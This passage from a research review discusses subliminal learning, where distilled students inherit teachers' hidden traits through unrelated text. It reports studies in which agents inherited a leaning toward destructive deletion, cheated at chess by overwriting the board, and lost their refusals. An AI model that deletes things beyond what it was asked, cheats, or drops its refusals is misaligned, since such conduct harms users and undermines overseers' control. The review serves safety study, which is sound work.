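Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave it 50 extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained only the teacher's ten digit outputs. The student then learned to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It recognised digits with high accuracy, although it had never trained on digit images or digit scores. Hinton's student, which recognised 3s it had never seen, had trained on the teacher's scores for "3". In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, a student whose starting weights differed from the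 teacher's learned nothing useful unless it first copied the untrained teacher's extra outputs, which restored part of the effect.

### Where the signal is, and what the student learns

One account of the mechanism explains where in the text the signal lies. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the signal to a small number of "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. This fits Tang and Yen's finding that leaving such positions out of the loss weakened the transfer.

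Blank and colleagues studied what changes inside the student using steering vectors, which are fixed directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

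This account explains how a student can acquire a preference for an animal from numbers that have nothing to do with animals. The vector changes both the numbers a model writes and what it says about animals. A student learns the vector because it helps predict the numbers, and what the student says about animals changes as a result. Another model represents animals and numbers differently, so the same vector would be of little use to it. Traits also vary in how well a vector captures them. For four animals, adding the vector to the original model never made it name the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences.

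Studies disagree on some details. Blank and colleagues found that transfer needs an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. It also finds that part of the signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each number. Artificial lists that kept only these frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia language models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

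### Full probabilities against sampled text

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison of signals in *Beyond Owls*. They created a task that no language model could have seen, which was to predict the four outputs of a small neural network with random weights from its four whole-number inputs. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned the task from 50,000 examples. This model, the teacher, then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and answered 10,000 everyday instructions. The researchers removed every continuation and answer that contained digits or words used in the task.

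Two students with the same base model trained on this text. One learned from the teacher's 32 highest token probabilities at each position, and the other from the sampled tokens alone. The first student's answers explained 38% of the variance in the hidden network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the task. The second student's answers explained 0%, although it did learn the answer format from the sampled tokens. Both students gave all their answers in the right format, which the untrained model did only 0.1% of the time.

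This is good evidence that full scores can pass more to the student than choices do, because only the training target differed. The effect was similar but weaker with two other random networks.

Training on sampled tokens was enough to strengthen an ability the student already had. The same Qwen model correctly counts letters in a list of words 27.3% of the time. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters well, then trained students on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The students' accuracy rose to 44.1% in the standard set-up, and to 59.8% when training changed only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

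In a third experiment, the teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The table shows the results together.

| Task | Student, sampled tokens | Student, top 32 probabilities | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden network, variance explained | 0% | 38% | 92% |
| Letter counting, accuracy | 59.8% | Not reported | 95.2% |
| French replies to women's names | 17.0% at best | 23.5% | 95.5% |

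The student trained on samples needed 4.5 million number lists to learn the French rule, 50 times as many as the students trained on probabilities. This agrees with the gradient argument, in which sampling only adds noise. However, the samples came from a different teacher, and the student's training settings also differed. Both kinds of student replied in English when the prompt had a man's name or no name, so they had learned the condition as well as the behaviour.

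These students also learned more than a single steering vector can reproduce. Dubiński and colleagues fitted a vector directly to the hidden network's task. It matched the student on ordinary test questions, but on inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector explained 11% of the variance and the student explained 29%.

The experiment that came closest to testing a dangerous habit used a chess game that an agent can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. Students learned to match a cheating teacher's top 32 probabilities on lists of numbers. They then tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training. The experiment did not test students trained on sampled tokens instead.

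*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied how many of the teacher's token probabilities the loss included. The student continued ordinary text, and a teacher that liked bears scored each continuation. The student picked up the teacher's preference at every setting the researchers report, most strongly with 5 to 30 tokens and less strongly with all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary. The researchers excluded runs that used only the top token because the students' general language ability collapsed.

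The text mentioned no bears, but the teacher put words related to its favourite animal among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the untrained model did. When the researchers removed the names of ten animals from the loss, transfer fell sharply, though not to zero. Much of what looked like a hidden signal was therefore visible in the teacher's probabilities for the trait itself, and filtering the text doesn't remove that part.

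### An agent that learned to delete from safe tasks

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested a trait very close to the one in the disk example. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks where the right response was deletion or a similar destructive action. They then had this teacher write short plans for safe tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. They discarded every plan they found that involved destroying something, and trained a student with the same base model on the rest.

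The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or take a reversible step. Its first choice was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

Some of this increase came from the teacher's style, not from a tendency to delete. The teacher's plans were short and committed immediately to one action, and a student that copies this style will sometimes commit to a destructive one. The researchers therefore trained a format-matched control, whose teacher learned from the same 150 tasks in the same format, with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one. A second control had a teacher trained on random harmless tasks.

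The first column below comes from the single-plan test. The second comes from a simulated system where the agents could look around before acting and their commands took effect.

| Student's teacher | Destructive first choice | Runs in which something was destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Trained on reversible actions (format-matched) | 6.9% | 11.2% |
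| Trained on destructive actions | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The gap between the last two rows, 28.6 percentage points in the first test and 22.7 in the second, is the best estimate of the effect of the teacher's leaning itself. The estimate is rough because results varied widely between runs. In three complete runs of the experiment, the first choice was destructive 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. Removing a single training example from the 8.8% run and retraining raised the rate to 27.8%.

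Dang and colleagues couldn't find what carried the trait. The actions in the student's training plans were milder than those in the format-matched control's plans, so copying them should have made the student more cautious. The filter removed far more of the biased teacher's plans than of the controls', and the mix of tasks that remained may have carried some information. But in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the plans and the trait still passed to the student.

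The leaning mostly affected what the student did by default. When a prompt forbade destruction, students broke the rule in at most 3% of trials in nearly every configuration. In the disk example, the student might therefore obey an explicit rule against deleting backups even if it had inherited a leaning toward deletion. The unfamiliar volume is at greater risk from that leaning because no rule mentions the volume.

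### Whether aversions pass as readily as attractions

The gradient argument applies equally to a loss that rewards deletion and one that punishes it. In practice, however, some training signals convey attractions better than aversions. Suppose a student is trained on the teacher's list of top tokens. If the teacher likes bears, "bear" rises into the list and the student can learn from it. If the teacher dislikes bears, the score for "bear" falls, but it was already too low for the list, so the student can learn the aversion only from its effects on other words.

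Aversions are also harder to measure. When an untrained model chooses a destructive action only 1.2% of the time, a cautious teacher can lower that rate by at most 1.2 percentage points.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether the loss of an aversion passes from teacher to student. They weakened refusal in two chat models by altering their activations, then had these teachers answer harmless prompts. The students, fresh copies of the same models, trained on those answers. The table shows what percentage of the teachers' and students' answers to 100 harmful requests were unsafe.

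| Suppression of the teacher's refusals | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The Qwen2.5 students became steadily less safe as their teachers did, but the Llama-2 students hardly changed until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. At the strongest setting, the Llama-2 student's increase in unsafe answers was 32% of its teacher's, and the Qwen2.5 student's was 61%.

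Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, but the students in the first row were trained the same way on answers from unaltered teachers and remained safe. König and colleagues did not include a control with the teacher's activations altered in a random direction, so some of the loss of refusals may come from training on disturbed text in general. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's answers to the test requests were degenerate. The researchers relied on a single automated judge and did not test teachers with stronger refusals than usual.

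The format-matched control in the deletion study used a cautious teacher, trained to archive or suspend instead of deleting. On tasks that called for deletion, this teacher's student took the reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the untrained model. Dang and colleagues warn that this may be ordinary imitation, because they filtered out only destructive plans and the student could have seen reversible actions in its training text.

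The same student learned to prefer archiving, but its results on the other tests show no general reluctance to destroy. It chose destruction first more often than the untrained model did, and more of its runs ended with something destroyed. Compared with the student of the random-task teacher, it did better when writing a single plan, but a larger share of its runs ended in destruction.

Tang and Yen's experiment is better evidence that an aversion can pass without examples, because their original models often accepted harm and so had room to improve. The harm-accepting teacher changed its students more than the harm-avoiding teacher did, but it had also changed much more from the original model itself, by 25.7 percentage points compared with 5.7. Relative to how much each teacher had changed, the aversion doesn't seem to have passed less readily, although its smallest effect on a student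 could easily be chance.

To settle the question, researchers could start with an agent that deletes backups in about half of ambiguous cases. They would train one teacher to delete them more often and another to delete them less often, by equal amounts. They would then compare students trained on text from each teacher that has nothing to do with backups.

### How much depends on a shared starting model

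Sharing a base model makes transfer much stronger, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* shows that it isn't necessary. The researchers trained Pythia students on numbers generated by teachers and counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student had the same base model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the base models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In OLMo models the gap was smaller, with gains of 9.6 and 2.5 points respectively.

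With soft labels, a shared base model gave no consistent advantage. The preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But when the researchers removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. This suggests that a student can learn a trait from a different model's scores for the relevant words, but mostly needs to share the teacher's base model to learn it from the other scores.

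Results for other traits are mixed. Dubiński and colleagues found that letter counting did not transfer from Qwen to a Nemotron model. In the deletion study, Qwen students of a Llama teacher chose destruction first 25.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.2% for untrained Qwen. However, one of the three runs fell well below the untrained rate.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used the weakness of this channel to keep an unwanted ability from passing to the student. Unlearning methods train a model to stop using an ability, but a little further training often brings it back. They trained a small model on English and Korean, used an unlearning method to suppress its Korean, and distilled it into a student with random starting weights. They did the same with a model trained on arithmetic, suppressing multiplication and division but keeping addition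 and subtraction.

The students learned from their teachers' full probabilities, including those on Korean text and multiplication problems, and copied the suppression. The researchers then retrained each model on the unwanted material for 500 steps at ten learning rates and recorded the best result for an attacker. The teachers quickly recovered the lost ability. The students relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never learned it.

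In another experiment, Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the starting weights by training two students to match the probabilities of a teacher that had never learned Korean. One student started from random weights and the other from the model that knew Korean. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the teacher. When they were retrained on Korean, the student that had started from random weights learned it at about the teacher's pace, while the other regained it quickly.

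A student's outputs can therefore closely match its teacher's without revealing which behaviours further training would bring back. This is a problem for every test of avoidance that measures only behaviour. If the disk agent's student once had a habit of deleting backups, distillation from a careful teacher might suppress the habit without removing it.

The shared start matters for different reasons in the two lines of research. In subliminal learning, the student starts without the trait and gains it by copying a closely related teacher. In the Korean experiment, the second student already had the ability, and copying the teacher failed to remove it. The student with random weights avoided both problems because it started without the ability and wasn't closely related to a teacher that might pass it on. Cloud and colleagues caution that distillation after unlearning might fail when the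 teacher and student have similar base models.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student starts with the weights

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ controls the amount of damage. The more damage they did, the more slowly the student relearned the unwanted ability and the more training it needed to recover its useful ones. At its strongest, the method resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

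The method worked less well when Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model. It slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5 points, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. When they damaged the model more heavily, it never recovered its general knowledge. They suspect that they trained it too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training.

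Removing an ability is also different from removing a habit. A model that has never learned Korean can't write it, but any agent that can delete old logs can also delete backups. Starting the student fresh could remove an inherited tendency to delete, but something would still have to teach the student which files to leave alone.

A developer who wants to keep the student's existing weights can instead limit how far training moves them. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for KL divergence from the student's original model, strongest in the first third of training and then fading to zero. Across five models trained on a biased teacher's number lists, the penalty cut the average increase in preference for the teacher's animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. When the students trained on the teacher's mathematical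 reasoning, it cut the increase from 3.3 points to 0.9, while their average gain in mathematics fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. Applying the same penalty late in training worked less well. The penalty presumably limits the transfer of a teacher's caution as much as that of its animal preference, so it suits a student that is already more careful than its teacher.
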